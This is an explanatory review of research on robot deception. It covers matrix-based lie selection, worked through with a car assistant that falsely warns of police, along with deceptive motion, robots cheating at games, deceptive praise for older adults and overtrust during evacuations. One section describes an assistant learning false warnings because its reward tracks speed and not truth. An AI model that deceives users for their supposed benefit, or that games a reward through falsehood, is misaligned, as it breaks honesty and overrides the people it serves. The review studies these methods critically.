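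They then simulated a hider and a seeker in an area with three corridors. The seeker had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors, and the hider could leave a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped much more often when it knew more about the seeker, in 95% of runs when it asked all three questions and 78% when it asked none. A seeker searching at random would miss it about 67% of the time.

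The physical experiment used two small wheeled robots and coloured markers standing on the way to three hiding places. The hider drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over. It then used these patterns to lie by driving towards one place, knocking over the markers that suggested it was hiding there, and turning off to hide somewhere else.

The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials, which is weak evidence that the deception worked. A seeker choosing at random would be wrong about 13 times in 20, and at least 15 times in roughly three out of ten such experiments. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the intended signal are better evidence. It fooled the seeker in all of them, which would happen by chance about once in 200 attempts. In the other seven trials the hider knocked over the wrong markers, and it escaped in two of those by luck. The method of choosing a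 signal worked, but the robot often failed to produce the signal it had chosen.

The seeker, however, was a machine programmed to treat the markers as reliable evidence. Georgia Tech announced that the results also applied to human-robot interaction because the researchers had treated deception in general terms, but nobody in these experiments tried to deceive a person. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019) object in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* that the method cannot deceive people, because people remember earlier encounters. This objection is strong for a robot that someone meets daily but weaker for the hospital drive, where the driver may hear only one false warning.

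### The hospital drive as a matrix

The procedure also applies to the assistant and the driver. All the scores below are invented. Suppose the assistant can display either a map or a view of the road, and that both parties' scores depend on whether the driver slows down, not on the display.

| Driver's action | Assistant's score | Driver's score, counting only time | Driver's score, counting time and crash risk |
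|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps speed | −5 | 4 | −6 |

The assistant's score changes by 10 when the driver slows down, and the assistant's own choice doesn't affect that score, so its dependence is 100/100, or 1. If the driver's score counts only time, slowing down changes it by −6. Correspondence is then 2 × (−6 × 10) / (36 + 100), or about −0.88. This is below −0.33, so the procedure then searches for a lie.

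Keeping speed is the action that hurts the assistant most. If the assistant subtracts 5 from the driver's score for keeping speed and adds 5 to the score for slowing down, the induced matrix has −1 for keeping speed and 3 for slowing down. Suppose the assistant can choose between two false signals. It predicts that a report of police would change the driver's scores to −3 for keeping speed and 2 for slowing down, while a report of loose gravel would leave them at 3 and −2. The distance from the induced matrix is about 2.2 for police and 6.4 for gravel, so the assistant reports police. It might choose differently if it predicted that this driver would welcome police as an escort to the hospital.

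The result changes if the driver's score includes the risk of crashing. Slowing down then improves the score by 4, correspondence rises to 2 × (4 × 10) / (16 + 100), or about 0.69, and the procedure no longer leads the robot to lie. The road is the same in both cases, so the false warning depends on whether the designer scores what the driver wants at that moment or what would be best for the driver overall.

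Wagner's *Lies and Deception* extends the framework to spoken lies and lets a robot transform its matrix before acting. An altruistic robot, for instance, replaces its own scores with its partner's. In either version of the hospital drive, an altruistic assistant would have the same scores as the driver, so correspondence would be 1 and the assistant would have no reason to lie. Under this procedure, an assistant that lies for the driver's safety must therefore score safety differently from the driver.

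The measure of conflict can also give odd results when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the bend is so dangerous that the assistant's scores become 30 and −30, while the value of the driver's time stays the same. Correspondence is then 2 × (−6 × 60) / (36 + 3,600), or about −0.2, and the procedure no longer recommends deception, even though the assistant has six times as much to gain from it. In a matrix this simple, this happens once one party's stake is roughly six times the other's. The procedure could therefore recommend deception in lesser emergencies but not in the gravest ones, the opposite of what a designer might expect.

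It also compares false signals only with one another, not with true statements. Telling the driver truthfully that the next bend is too tight for this speed might work just as well.

### Learning from past rescues

Shim and Arkin's method for search and rescue relies on precedents. Human rescuers sometimes hide how bad an injury is, because a panicking victim can be harder to save. Shim and Arkin want a robot to do the same, but only when the deception benefits the victim.

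Their technique, case-based reasoning, stores past situations together with what the robot did and how well that worked. In their fire example, a situation consists of the victim's breathing, pulse, heartbeat and emotion, plus temperature and gas readings. The robot acts either truthfully or in one of two deceptive ways, using speech, gesture, facial expression and its distance from the victim. An expert rates the benefit to the victim from −3 to +3.

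When the robot meets a new victim, it scores every stored case for similarity, giving emotion and temperature double weight. It takes the closest cases, discards those without a positive benefit, and picks one of the rest at random, favoring those with better results. It then adjusts that case's action using fixed rules. Afterwards, an expert rates the result, and the robot stores the new case or merges it with similar ones.

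In the worked example, the victim is afraid and breathing normally but has an abnormal pulse and heartbeat. One stored case, a frightened victim with normal vital signs, matches on features worth 6 of the 8 points of weight. The robot had deceived that victim, with a benefit of +2, so it initially selects the same deceptive action. But a rule requires the truthful action whenever at least two vital signs are abnormal, so the robot tells the truth. Another rule requires the truthful action when the surroundings are very dangerous.

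These rules make the method more cautious than its purpose suggests, because they rule out deception in some of the emergencies where a rescuer might most want to calm someone. They also show the value of putting a fixed limit on a flexible choice. The practical weakness is that the expert must judge whether a lie helped a victim, perhaps without knowing how the victim would have reacted to the truth.

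The starting cases in this example came from experts' predictions. Shim and Arkin had not tested the method on victims or volunteers in their 2015 work, but they were preparing human studies. Their 2016 paper, *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, tested deception on people in a much less dangerous situation. In that study, 34 adults aged 58 to 95 sorted pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot or a screen told them whether each answer was right. For half the participants, this feedback became falsely positive after they had made more than two mistakes.

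With the robot, people who received false praise answered an average of 5.33 questions correctly, compared with 6.6 for those who received honest feedback. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that the lies improved performance. The deceived group reported less frustration, time pressure and effort, but Shim and Arkin compared six ratings, and only the difference in effort remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Because the false praise was scripted, the experiment tested one possible benefit of robot deception but not the method for choosing the deception.

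### Deception by movement

People infer where a robot is going from how it moves, which gives it a way to mislead them without speaking. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied a robot that approaches one of two objects while an observer guesses which. They asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths, and three main strategies emerged:

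- An exaggerated path heads conspicuously for the wrong object and turns to the right one late.
- A switching path alternates between the two.
- An ambiguous path favours neither for as long as possible.

Exaggeration accounted for 67% of the novices' paths, switching for 14% and ambiguity for about 5%.

To let a robot generate such paths itself, Dragan and colleagues modelled the observer as someone who expects efficient movement. For each object, the model adds the effort of the path so far to the least effort needed to reach the object from there, then subtracts the least effort needed from the start. This gives the size of the robot's detour if that object is its goal. The probability the observer gives to the object falls exponentially as the detour grows. In an invented example, if the detour is 0.2 for the left bottle and 2.2 for the right, and both seemed equally likely at first,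 the observer should be about 88% sure that the left bottle is the goal.

A computer can then search for the path that makes the wrong object look as likely as possible throughout, which produces exaggeration. Giving the search other goals produces switching and ambiguity. In an online comparison with 313 people, exaggeration deceived best, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model also worked for a physical robot arm with seven joints, whose movements 120 people judged online. In one test, however, a path drawn by a novice, in which the robot hovered around the wrong object, fooled people for longer than the model's smoother path.

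Twelve people played against the robot arm in person, trying to grab the bottle it was reaching for. After it deceived them, they rated it a better opponent but less trustworthy. Only seven thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two attributed the movement to a programmer and three gave it an innocent explanation, such as the arm needing to stretch. The group is too small for precise estimates, but these reactions suggest that a movement can mislead people without their seeing it as a lie.

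In an earlier study, *Can a robot deceive humans?* (2010), Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito used a robot's movement to conceal how fast it could go. People played a Japanese children's game similar to red light, green light with a robot that at first moved only slowly, so they assumed it was slow. It then moved much faster than they expected, which gave them the impression that they had been deceived. Hiding an ability in this way could be more serious in traffic than hiding a destination, as Dragan's robot did, because pedestrians decide whether to cross by judging how quickly a vehicle could reach them.

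An obvious trick works less well when a robot repeats it. When 51 people each watched six deceptive approaches, the exaggerated path fooled everyone in its group the first time, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the exaggerated path was much less effective because people had learned to expect the opposite of what it suggested. The most successful strategy began with an exaggerated path and then mixed deceptive and honest ones at random. The honest paths kept people willing to believe the deceptive ones. Similarly, a car assistant that usually reports police correctly would deceive a driver more easily than one that gives a false report on every journey.

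Ayub and colleagues extended this to 20 rounds with a simulated mobile robot and 60 participants. Their program made the robot less likely to choose a strategy it had already used. One strategy was to take a direct path to the real target, which can mislead people who have come to expect a trick. The program deceived people more effectively than choosing strategies at random.

Dragan and colleagues note that a robot can use the same mathematics to avoid deceiving people by accident, because it can calculate how misleading its movement would be. A self-driving car, for instance, could check whether steering round a pothole would look to a cyclist like the start of a turn.

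### Deception that training produces

A robot can learn to deceive people through training, even if no designer chose to make it lie. For example, a driving assistant rewarded for slowing drivers down tries many messages during training and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by braking. If "police ahead" slows drivers when there are no police, the assistant learns to say it then too, because the reward depends on the car's speed and not on whether the message is true. Making the reward also depend on the message's truth would remove this incentive, provided that the training system could check it.

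Floreano and colleagues' robots evolved false signals about food, which is evidence that this can happen in physical robots. According to Wagner and Arkin, the work used real robots as well as simulations, and the deception required little or no planning. The robots did not need a model of their victims or a list of possible lies, because selection kept whatever signals helped their senders. However, their task was simple, and they deceived only other robots.

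Newer robots can run on much more general models. A language model produces text, which other software may turn into commands for the robot. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements more directly. The robots studied by Floreano, Wagner and Arkin, and Dragan predate these models, so those studies cannot show how often such a model would mislead someone.

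*What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024), a Georgia Tech thesis, argues that a robot designed to learn from people and behave with social competence may copy their lies, because people often lie successfully in social situations. This is plausible for white lies, which are common in conversation. But it is a prediction about what robots might learn, and a robot that learns from people would also see them object to lies.

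Deception in text is weaker evidence about robots. The deceptive game character that Starace and colleagues describe did not have to steer a machine or read a sensor. A model that writes a deceptive plan may fail to carry it out, just as Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot knocked over the wrong markers in 7 of 20 trials. A test that examined only a robot's text would also miss deception through its path or speed. To find out whether a model deceives people when it controls a car, researchers would have to compare what the sensors detected with what the car said and did, and with what the driver came to believe.

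## How robot deception differs from deception by people and by software

On the hospital drive, a false report of police could come from a passenger, a navigation app on the driver's phone or the car's robotic assistant. All three could use the same words, and the driver might brake just as hard each time. The three differ in how they can mislead, what the driver assumes they know, how the driver explains the falsehood afterwards and how far it can spread. Researchers have tested some of these differences on people but have only argued for others.

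### Channels and hidden facts

A robot can mislead people through speech, movement or appearance, as a person can, whereas an app has only sound and a screen. But people have much less experience of reading robots than of reading other people. A driver who sees a passenger grip the door handle recognises fear. If the car slows down while warning of police, the driver may take the slowing as confirmation, although the same program produced both. People do notice some deceptive movements. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, participants rated the robot as less reliable and less safe when it dodged their hands than when it handed over the cone directly, though they enjoyed the dodging more.

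The driver also knows roughly what a passenger can see, because both are looking through the same windscreen. For example, the driver knows that the passenger can't see round the next bend. A car may have radar and reports from other vehicles, so the driver can't easily judge what information it has. A lie about something the driver can't see is therefore more believable from the car than from the passenger. The same is true of the phone app, which may receive reports from other road users.

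Psychologists who study conformity distinguish informational influence, where people change their answer because someone else probably knows better, from normative influence, where they change it to fit in. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* reports that when earlier researchers separated the two, informational influence was similar for computers, robots and humans, while normative influence was stronger from humans. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* adds that people follow computers and robots particularly when a task is difficult or time is short, because they treat the machine as better at analysis. A driver who accepts a warning about a hidden stretch of road is relying on information, so on this evidence a phone might mislead the driver about as easily as a robot.

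### Whether people think a robot can lie

A driver's reaction to a robot's deception depends on whether the driver thinks the robot meant to deceive, though philosophers may doubt that a robot can intend anything. In *Can a Robot Lie*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply the ordinary concept of lying to robots. Most accounts of that concept have three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Earlier research on human speakers found that falsity matters least. If someone invents a story that happens to be true, most people still call it a lie.

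Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of 333, after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers. Each person read one version of a story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, and tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In half the versions the manager is in her office, so the statement is false, and in the other half she has just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so it is accidentally true.

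When the statement was false, 92% of readers said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Readers also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale of 1 to 7, and the ratings for the human and the robot did not differ significantly.

The results for intention were less uniform. Kneer's regression figures imply that when the statement was false, about 83% of readers thought the human intended to deceive the guest and 85% thought the robot did. When the statement was accidentally true, the figures were about 97% for the human and 78% for the robot, a gap too large to put down to chance. Readers still seem to have attributed a bad intention to the human even though the guest came to no harm, but to have been somewhat readier to excuse the robot.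 The equivalent on the hospital drive would be an assistant that invents a patrol car when there happens to be one round the bend.

The experiment is good evidence that people find it natural to describe a robot as lying, but weaker evidence about how they would react to a real robot that lied. The readers were not in a guest's position, faced no time pressure and had nothing to lose. Kneer calls for laboratory experiments with physical robots to check the results.

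### The robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors

One such experiment already existed, and its results look quite different. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues had university students (73, according to the review by Esposito and colleagues) play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot built to resemble an infant. A researcher secretly controlled the robot, a method known as the Wizard of Oz technique. One group played against an honest robot. With the second group, the robot declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost or tied. With the third, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture each time.

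According to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, players thought the robot was malfunctioning when it only made a false announcement, but thought it was cheating when it changed its gesture. The changed gesture also made players more engaged and led them to attribute more agency, or purposeful action, to the robot. The experimenters assessed this partly from the players' choice of verbs, since "it changed its hand to win" implies intent in a way that "its hand moved" does not.

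Later experiments suggest that the gesture looked deliberate because the robot gained from it, not just because the robot moved. In a 2015 study by Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues, the robot changed its gesture sometimes to win, sometimes to lose and sometimes to tie. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. Shkolnikov's test for deceptive mechanisms similarly looks for errors that favour the system.

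Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people play 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. Twice in the middle of the game, after losing a round, the robot changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player or stretched its hand, depending on the group. Those two rounds accounted for 35% of all the words that players in the cheating group spoke, compared with 6.5% in the stretching group. Two rounds out of 30 is 6.7%, so stretching prompted little or no extra talk, while cheating made people talk to the robot much more. In written answers afterwards, players described the cheating robot as an agent, with intentions or desires, significantly more often than the stretching one. They did not do so significantly more often for cheating than for swearing or insults, so the experiment does not show that this effect is unique to cheating.

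Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) compared human and robot cheats directly in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*. They showed people videos of the board game Battleship, in which players guess where their opponent's ships are. In the dishonest games, a human or a robot moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Each of the 179 people included in the analysis saw one honest game and one dishonest game with the same kind of player, human or robot.

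| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Cheating lowered the two players' trustworthiness scores by similar amounts, 3.5 points for the human and about 3.3 for the robot. It raised the human's intentionality score by about 0.8 and the robot's by 0.4, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The clearest difference was in intelligence scores, where cheating lowered the human's and raised the robot's. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers judged each player against others of its kind, and that cheating seemed clever for a robot.

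### How both findings can hold

Kneer's readers called a robot's false statement a lie, while Short and colleagues' players called one a malfunction. The most important difference is probably what each group knew about the robot. Kneer told readers that the robot, Ken, thinks the manager is in her office, so they did not have to work out whether it knew the truth. Nobody told the players what their robot, Nico, believed. When it announced a win that it had not earned, it might have misread the player's hand, lost track of the score or played the wrong recording.

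The falsehoods also differed in how easily people could check them. The hotel guest could not see into the manager's office, so the lie could work. Both hands were in plain view during the game, so Nico's announcement could not fool anyone about who had won. People expect a liar to say something believable, so a fault better explains an obviously false statement. The changed gesture is harder to explain as a fault, because the robot had to choose the one gesture that beat the player's hand and do so only after losing or tying.

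The questions may also have contributed. Kneer asked readers whether Ken lied, yes or no, without offering "Ken malfunctioned" as an answer. Short and colleagues asked players an open question about whether anything in the robot's behaviour had seemed unusual. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, also distinguishes between describing a robot as having beliefs and thinking that it really has them. A reader may say that Ken lied only because "lie" is the most convenient word. Kneer has some evidence against this reading, because most people in related studies who could have put a robot's "knowledge" in quotation marks chose not to.

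People sometimes blame a robot for its words and excuse its movements. Most of the players who heard Sebo and colleagues' robot say that it had hit the wrong button, an excuse that served its interests, still thought it had lied. Five of the twelve people who played against Dragan and colleagues' robot arm did not think its misleading movements were deliberate. Whether the behaviour makes sense as a way of getting something seems to matter more than whether the robot speaks or moves.

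The false police warning has features of both experiments. Like the hotel guest, the driver cannot check the statement, so the driver may well believe it. But nobody tells the driver what the assistant's sensors detected, and the assistant does not obviously benefit from slowing the car. A driver who later learns that the road was empty is therefore likely to suspect a fault, at least the first time. A passenger who admitted to seeing no police would find it harder to claim the warning was a mistake.

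However, people sometimes suspect a robot's motives. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a human or a robot offered people either a cookie or a cookie with two dollars. People were warier of the more generous offer and imagined hidden drawbacks, even when a robot made it. A car that volunteers unusually helpful advice could arouse the same suspicion, though a driver in a hurry has little time to think about it.

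### The same false praise from a robot and a screen

Testing whether a body makes a lie more effective would require telling people the same lie with and without a robot. A 2016 study by Shim and Arkin comes close. In it, 34 older adults sorted pills while answering memory questions, once with a small humanoid robot and once with a monitor, and the order varied. The robot made a happy gesture after a correct answer and a disappointed gesture after a wrong one, while the monitor turned green or red for two seconds. Shim and Arkin deceived half of the participants, who received the same false praise from both devices.

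People answered an average of 6.41 of the ten questions correctly with the robot and 5.38 with the monitor, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their opinions of the feedback differed more between the robot and the monitor than their scores did.

| Rating of the feedback, from 1 to 5 | Robot | Monitor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorable rather than noticeable | 2.44 | 3.00 | 0.023 |
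| Helpful | 3.53 | 3.14 | 0.036 |
| Trustworthy | 4.42 | 4.02 | 0.045 |
| Humanlike | 2.64 | 1.96 | 0.0006 |
| Conscious | 4.08 | 2.94 | below 0.0001 |
| Interactive | 3.94 | 1.91 | below 0.0001 |

Shim and Arkin concluded that people find a humanoid robot's feedback more noticeable, helpful and trustworthy than a screen's. But they made six comparisons, and a standard correction for that lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008. Only three of the differences meet it, so the study is good evidence that the robot seemed more alive than the screen, but not that people trusted it more. A body might still matter, since one participant described "a sense of wanting to please the robot", which people seldom feel toward a screen.

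The larger problem is that these averages combine people who received honest feedback with people who received false feedback. Deceived participants got about two false responses each from the robot, so only about one in ten robot responses across the whole sample was false, and the ratings mostly describe honest feedback. Measuring what the body adds to a lie would require comparing the effect of switching from honest to false feedback when the robot gives it and when the monitor does. Shim and Arkin do not report this comparison. The robot's gesture of delight also expressed more than a green light on the monitor, so the body was not the only difference between the two devices. A video of the same robot on the monitor would have been a fairer match.

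Newer experiments vary the body or the face, but do not settle the question. In *Too good to be true*, people accepted more offers from a human who was there in person than from one on a screen, but physical presence made no difference for the robot. That counts against a general rule that a body makes a robot more persuasive. Other results point the other way, such as the experiment in which people were more willing to throw books away for a robot in the room than for one on a video link. Neither experiment involved a lie, and the tasks differ greatly, since accepting a cookie is a personal choice and throwing away someone's books is an act of obedience.

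Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, did use lies and kept them constant. A robotic head called Furhat, whose face is projected on a mask, gave ten short lessons to 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. Eight of the lessons were deceptive, including one in which the robot said that people in Suriname eat penguins for dinner. All the pupils heard the same recorded voice, but half saw a realistic human face and the other half an anime face. Most pupils believed the falsehoods, and the anime face was less effective at deceiving them.

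This suggests that appearance can change how well a lie works even if the words and voice stay the same. But only 11 pupils saw each face, and they sat in groups of two to four, where one pupil's laugh could have alerted the rest. Both faces were also projected on the same head, so the experiment compares two robots rather than a robot with software. The result would be relevant to the hospital drive only if a driver with a few seconds to act looked at the assistant's face, and most driving assistants don't have one.

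### Signs that give a liar away

People who lie sometimes show what researchers call leakage, which is involuntary signs of nervousness or guilt, such as a strained voice. Robots do not get nervous. Salem and Sumi point out that robots lack the bodily cues people use to judge a speaker, and that a robot's gaze is ambiguous because designers may make it look away just to suggest that it is thinking.

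The advantage this gives a robot is limited, because people show only faint signs of lying. *RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, reports contradictory findings for most of these signs. In one large analysis, only a higher voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable, and even those effects weakened over time. Combinations of signs work better. Researchers who recorded whole-body movement with sensor suits could tell lies from truth 74.4% of the time, but a driver has no such equipment. Liars with a strong reason to be believed also control their speech better, though some strain in the voice remains. What people say, including contradictions and missing detail, reveals lies more reliably than how they say it, but a two-word warning such as "police ahead" leaves little room for contradiction.

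Esposito and colleagues propose building leakage into robots: a robot that tells a white lie would also show signs of discomfort, giving the person some chance of noticing the lie. They expect this to make the robot seem more human and its deception more transparent, and to reduce the loss of trust.

Their planned experiment uses the code-breaking game Mastermind. A student tries to guess a hidden row of coloured pegs, and a Furhat robot gives feedback on each guess. In one condition, the robot calmly praises the student regardless of performance. In another, it gives the same false praise while widening its eyes as if afraid, blinking 50% more often, raising its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, repeating itself, and pausing for 300 to 500 milliseconds. In the control condition, its feedback is accurate. Students would first get used to the robot's normal behaviour, because they need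 to know its usual blink rate to recognise an unusual one. The researchers predict that trust will be highest in the control condition and lowest when the robot lies without any signs.

Esposito and colleagues presented this in March 2025 as a design with hypotheses, and left the experiment to future work. It may not protect a driver. In a typical male voice, a rise of 10 to 15 hertz is about one and a half to two semitones, which is easy to miss over engine noise. A pause of half a second could pass for a slow connection. If the signs were obvious enough for every driver to notice, the lie would no longer work, and the maker would have little reason to include it.

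The proposal also requires the robot's software to identify which of its statements are false. That is simple for a scripted lie, because the programmer can attach the signs of guilt to it. It is much harder for a system that learned in training that warning of police ahead slows drivers down, because the program may not label those warnings as lies anywhere. Drivers who had learned to expect signs of guilt might then trust such a system more because it spoke calmly. The frightened face would itself be a superficial-state deception, as the robot feels no fear. A plain indicator of whether a sensor had confirmed the warning would be more honest and easier to read.

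### Blame, copies and physical harm

A driver knows whom to blame if a passenger lies about police, but when a robot lies, people's answers depend on the question. Kneer's readers blamed the robot receptionist as much as the human one, but the question mentioned only the receptionist, Ken, so they could not divide the blame between Ken, the hotel and the manufacturer. AIhub reports that people in the survey by Rosero and colleagues tended to blame developers or owners for deceptions they found unacceptable. Both results can be true, because people can blame both a robot and its maker. Kneer is concerned, however, that blaming the robot may reduce the blame placed on its maker, and cites experiments conducted with Michael Stuart in which people judged humans less harshly when they acted through robots. A company could also use an app to deflect blame, so the problem is not limited to robots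 with bodies.

A machine's lie can also reach more people than a person's. A passenger can mislead one driver at a time, but if a manufacturer sent faulty software to 200,000 cars (an invented figure), all of them could report imaginary police on the same afternoon. Checking with a second car would not help, because agreement between two copies of the same program is not independent evidence. Dragan and colleagues' exaggerated path became less effective when the same people saw it repeatedly. The false police warning would lose its effect more slowly, because most drivers in a fleet may be hearing it for the first time.

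An app can spread at least as widely, so the number of copies distinguishes machines from people, but not robots from software. Having many copies also helps with safety. Engineers can compare thousands of warnings with the cars' sensor records, find a pattern that no single driver could see, and remove the lie from every copy at once, which they couldn't do with dishonest passengers.

Robots are often said to be more dangerous deceivers because they act in the physical world, and this is true when the robot's own movement does the harm. A pedestrian who misjudges how fast a delivery robot can go may be hit without doing anything further that might reveal the mistake. A false answer on a screen usually harms nobody until a person acts on it, which leaves time to reconsider.

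The police warning fits this contrast less well. A car at 90 kilometres an hour travels 25 metres every second, whether the driver is reacting to the assistant, a phone or a shout from the back seat. The harm happens quickly because of the car the driver is controlling, not because of the deceiver's body. A robotic assistant becomes more dangerous than an app when it can also brake or steer, or when drivers believe it because they know it senses the road.

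### Measured and argued differences

The evidence that robot deception differs from deception by people is stronger than the evidence that it differs from deception by software, mainly because more experimenters have compared robots with people.

| Point of comparison | Robot compared with a person | Robot compared with software on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Measured in part: people notice deceptive gestures, but few studies match them with a human's | Argued: software has no body to move |
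| Access to hidden facts | Informational influence measured as similar; the driver's difficulty in judging what a car can sense is argued | Informational influence measured as similar |
| Involuntary signs | Human signs measured as weak; their absence in robots follows from how robots work; deliberate signs untested in *RoboLeaks* | No difference expected |
| Motives | Measured: similar when a story states what the robot thinks, less certain when people must infer it | Not isolated in these experiments |
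| Blame | Measured: equal in Kneer's story, but people also blame makers | Argued to be similar |
| Effect of a body on the lie | Not isolated | Not isolated: Shim and Arkin combined honest and false feedback |
| Number of copies | Argued, from how software spreads | Argued to be similar |
| Speed of physical harm | Argued to depend mostly on the situation | Argued to be faster if the robot itself moves |

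An experiment in a driving simulator could fill the most important gap by separating the effect of a lie from the effect of its source. Drivers would hear the same false warning, in the same voice, from a passenger, a phone or the car, and a matching set of drivers would hear a true one. Researchers would then compare how hard each group braked and what the drivers said when they learned the truth.

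## What danger and lack of time change

People usually catch a false claim by checking it, asking someone else or waiting to see what happens. Someone in a smoke-filled corridor can do little of this. If a robot says the exit on the left is clear, walking to the corner to look takes seconds the person may need to escape. Smoke may hide the signs, other people there may know no more, and anyone who finds the exit blocked may not have time to turn back.

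Wrong information is dangerous in this way even when nobody is lying. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told people to return to their desks. A later correction could help only those who could still get out.

### When checking is worth the time

Checking a claim makes sense when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and k the cost of checking. Someone who acts at once has an expected loss of p × L. Someone who checks always loses k but avoids L. It therefore pays to check when

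p × L > k

or, put another way, when p is greater than k / L. The left-hand side is the risk in Wagner and colleagues' account of trust.

Suppose that a wrong exit delays an evacuee by 120 seconds, that looking round the corner first takes 30 seconds, and that the evacuee thinks one in ten of the robot's directions is false. Acting at once then loses an average of 0.1 × 120, or 12 seconds, which is less than the 30 seconds needed to check. Checking would save time on average only if the evacuee thought more than one direction in four (30/120) was false.

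A robot could exploit that margin. If it lied one time in five, an evacuee who knew this would still be better off not checking, and would lose 24 seconds per direction on average. Lack of time therefore helps a deceiver even against someone who reasons perfectly.

Danger alone has the opposite effect, because a larger L lowers the threshold. A nurse checks a robot's tablet boxes because a wrong tablet can kill and looking takes very little time. Urgency helps the deceiver by raising k, and it can also make checks less reliable. If a hurried glance exposes only half of all false claims, it prevents only half the expected loss, and the evacuee's threshold doubles to 0.5. A faster check would help the evacuee. If the robot could show a trustworthy live picture of the exit in three seconds, the threshold would drop to 0.025.

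People are less likely to check and correct a machine when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. They were in no danger, so the effect doesn't depend on fear.

### How an honest record helps a later lie

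The evacuee has to estimate p, and a robot can lower the estimate by telling the truth. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes no prior knowledge and puts the chance that the next claim is false at 1/(n + 2) after n true claims and no false ones. The evacuee in the example would check the first direction, when the estimate is 0.5. The estimate falls to exactly 0.25 after two true directions and to 0.2 after three, so the evacuee stops checking and would not catch a lie told as the fourth direction. After 18 true directions the estimate is 0.05, and checking would be worthwhile only if a wrong exit wasted more than ten minutes.

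This method works better for a faulty robot than for a dishonest one. A loose sensor may fail on any day, but a dishonest robot lies when lying serves its purpose. Hundreds of honest directions to meeting rooms are weak evidence of what such a robot will do in a fire, because the fire may give it its first reason to mislead people.

The record also doesn't have to come from the evacuee's own experience. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied three possible sources of overtrust in a pet-feeding robot: a person's own experience with it, a demonstration of its skill, and reports from other users. A deceiver could stage the demonstration or invent the reports.

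### When the loss is death

Seconds are a poor measure of loss if taking the wrong exit can kill. Treating L as infinite is also wrong, because delay can kill too. If L were infinite, p × L would exceed k whenever p was above zero, and the evacuee would have to check every claim while the fire spread.

A better comparison uses the chance of dying, both for checking the robot's directions and for following them unchecked. As an invented example, suppose a blocked exit kills half of the people who go to it, and a 30-second delay to check adds 2 percentage points to the risk of death. If p is the chance that the robot sends people to a blocked exit, checking is safer when p × 0.5 is greater than 0.02, so the threshold for p is 0.04. If the fire grows so fast that the same delay adds 10 points, the threshold rises to 0.2.

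Even this version assumes that the evacuee can estimate these numbers in a corridor full of smoke. It also relies on averages, which make most sense for losses that a person can survive and learn from. A driver learns to trust a navigation app less if it keeps choosing slow routes, but someone who dies at a blocked exit can't revise their estimate. The rule also leaves out the evacuee's option of ignoring the robot and going back the way they came.

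### The staged fire

That option was open to the 42 volunteers in Georgia Tech's mock fire. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The robot led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

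Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, using white arms to point to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in the other direction, marked with exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials of other failures. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. By his count, 39 people followed the robot or stood by it. Wagner and colleagues later put the number at 40, made up of 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot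 fail and all 13 who had not.

The volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. In one trial, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, with no visible way out. Some people still followed its directions, and most did not take the safe way back to the entrance.

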